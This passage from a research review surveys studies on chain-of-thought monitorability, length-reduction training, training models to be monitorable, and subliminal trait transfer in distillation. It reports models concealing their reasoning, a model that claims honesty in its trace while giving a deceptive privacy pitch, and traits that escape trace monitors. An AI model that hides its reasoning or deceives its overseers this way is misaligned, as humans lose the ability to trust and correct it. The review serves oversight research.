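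A trace can also leave out steps without hindering monitoring. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication and doesn't write down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace isn't completely faithful, but a monitor that can fill in that fact can still follow it. The researchers therefore care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring, and consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure.

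Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that researchers should test the two properties separately. In one of their studies, DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws. Removing a direction in its activations associated with identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence that the written step reflects something the model uses. But a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the trace and the reference answer, graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common grade.

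In the other study, the same model followed a false hint from an expert. A monitor correctly classified all 22 test cases, but a rule that used only the final answer would have done the same, so the result doesn't show whether the trace helped. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism behind the behaviour failed.

The security study is only suggestive, because the effect of removing the direction was borderline compared with chance, and judging whether an analysis is technically correct is harder than spotting most kinds of misbehaviour. Even so, a monitor can fail on a faithful trace or succeed without using the trace at all. Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which property they claim, what kind of reasoning text they examined, and whether they tested or assumed each link from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict. They also distinguish raw traces from provider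 summaries, which may drop signs of doubt or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

### Training for shorter reasoning

Developers often train models to write shorter reasoning traces because long ones are expensive. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested how this affects both properties. They trained three models on 2,223 competition maths problems, using rewards that constrained length in different ways, such as a fixed limit or a target in the prompt.

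They scored a trace's faithfulness by how much it helped other models predict the answer to a similar question, as a share of the largest possible improvement. For Olmo3-7B before this training, the traces raised the predictors' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the possible gain. Training with a length target shortened its traces by about 70% and lowered its score to about 21%. Across all three models, the score fell significantly in 11 of 15 cases.

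Most of the loss came from less consistent answers. On a diabetes prediction task, the original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces listed glucose as the main factor. After training with one of the length targets, its traces still listed glucose as the main risk, but it answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal levels. Traces can be shortened without this loss, as with one method that cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

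Monitorability declined less. When the researchers gave the models information about a user's views, a monitor could still tell when this had influenced the answer, and no model's g-mean² fell by more than 0.08. With misleading cues in medical questions, most models lost 0.1 or less, but all three trained to the tightest length target lost more than 0.2. At that target, Qwen3-8B seemed to ignore the cue in 40% of the traces that led to the cued answer, up from 6%. The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's traces than on their final length.

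These students learned from rewards, so the results may not apply to a student that copies another model's condensed traces. Still, the results suggest comparing such a student's traces with those it wrote before training, as well as with a fixed standard of length.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

Fu and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly, using pairs of prompts in which only one prompt contained an added influence, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive. In one method, a copy of the model received extra instructions to explain in its traces how the influence affected its decision, and the student trained on those traces without seeing the instructions. In another, the student wrote its own traces, and the instructed copy supplied target probabilities for each token. The copy did not see the correct answers in either method, which avoids one problem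 with answer-conditioned traces.

The remaining method used rewards. A response earned 4 points if the model followed the influence and wrote in the trace that it had. It lost 2 points if only one of these was true and earned nothing if neither was. The table shows g-mean²-style scores out of 100 with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor.

| Model | Before training | Instructed traces | Target probabilities | Rewards |
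|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.9 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 74.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 45.8 | 65.3 | 57.2 | 76.3 |

Across three monitors, every average score rose after training when computed with the upper bound on sensitivity, and 26 of 27 rose when computed with the lower bound. In one example, the prompt pressured Qwen3.5-9B to get downloads for a data-collecting app by promoting it as private. Before training, the model wrote in its trace that it would refuse to deceive anyone, but its answer advertised the app's privacy. Two monitors missed the prompt's influence in all four attempts, and the third detected it once. After training, the model gave the same kind of answer, but its trace linked the answer to the pressure for downloads, and all three monitors detected the influence every time.

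Fu and colleagues don't claim that the traces became more faithful. A model also gets a higher reward for giving a deceptive answer and admitting it than for staying honest, so training could teach it to give in to pressure more often as well as to report doing so.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, avoid monitors and labels altogether. The model writes several traces z₁, …, zₙ for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. The reward for trace zᵢ and its output oᵢ is

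[log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] / length of oᵢ.

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.4 on average across the traces, the numerator is log(0.8/0.4) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the output is equally likely after any trace, the reward is zero. Training concentrates on the least informative traces. A penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, to keep it from inventing a private code.

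After training shortened GPT-OSS-120B's traces, this method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA, as rated by another model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24%. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict from partial traces. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. In other experiments, the method restored some monitorability to models that had learned to conceal their reasoning.

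Rewarding traces that make the answer likely would not necessarily turn Student C into Student A, because a trace that just states the answer can earn a high reward however the model arrived at it. Anwar and colleagues checked whether individual passages changed the probability of the final answer. In the model with shortened traces, the share of traces with at least one such passage rose from 37% to 42%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Neither this method nor those of Fu and colleagues has been shown to repair a student trained only on another system's answers.

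### Traits that arrive without a reason

A student can also acquire a trait that nothing in its training data seems to mention. Alex Cloud and others reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any response that contains anything but numbers. The student trains on the remaining responses without seeing the instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, it may answer "cat" much more often than it did before training.

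Cloud and others found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, and they offered a theoretical explanation. In a simplified version, the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave it the trait. If J describes how outputs on the number prompts respond to changes in the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number, and

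Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore never points away from the change that produced the trait, even though the prompts have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

A shared base model matters a great deal but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every control student, and measured how far those students exceeded their own matched controls.

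| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfers between different models often followed long training that also made the students worse at language. Even within one model, the effect can depend on the prompt and the training method. Nief and colleagues found that a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named wolves in 50% of responses under that prompt but 13% with no system prompt. They also found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, still found it in a small Pythia model after training all the weights.

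An outside developer who copies a proprietary model usually starts from a different base, so transfer through numbers alone is probably weak. A company that trains one of its models on another from the same base is more exposed to such transfer. Final responses may also carry more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering.

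Monitoring is difficult here because the training data contains no reason for the trait. A student that has come to prefer cats might write that they are independent and playful, but it did not acquire the preference by considering those qualities. A monitor could still notice the preference if it appears in the trace. But choosing an answer based on a preference takes little reasoning, so the student may not need to write the preference down.

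### Checks on a student and its training data

The simplest precaution is to record how each trace was produced. Lee and colleagues recommend auditing this because a filter that checks only the final answer doesn't detect whether the writer already knew it. A useful record would state which model wrote the trace, whether it was given the answer, and whether another model shortened or rewrote the text. Without a record, a developer can still measure how often traces state the answer early, as Lee and colleagues did. But systems such as RECAST and CoTranslator remove or reduce the signs that the writer knew the answer, so inspecting the text can't reliably show how it was produced.

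The record should also cover whether the traces themselves were graded during training. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the traces of several models. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading traces because it expects that enough of this grading would make them less informative.

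After fine-tuning, a developer can check that the model still writes traces and then test whether its answers depend on them. Lobo and colleagues tried truncating traces and replacing them with filler after training on answers, and Jiang and colleagues compared truncated traces from the same student before and after it trained on worked solutions. The test should include questions that the student can't answer without a trace, since a trace may matter only on those. Reading for signs of doubt isn't enough, because Jiang and colleagues found that after training, hedging still helped identify the weaker steps within a trace but did not reflect the overall rise in false steps.

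A developer can also run the monitorability tests before and after fine-tuning, at similar trace lengths, and compare a monitor that reads the reasoning with one that sees only the answer. OpenAI publishes such results for its own models, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues made the before-and-after comparison for shorter reasoning. None of the studies described here did so for a model trained only on another system's answers.

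Hidden traits need a different check because the student's traces may not mention them. Tang and colleagues compared each student with a control trained on the outputs of a teacher without the trait. Testing only for the teacher's known traits could miss others, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits by finding which words the change in the student's weights makes more likely. This method requires the base model and the trained add-on but not the training data, so a developer could use it even when nobody recorded where the data came from.
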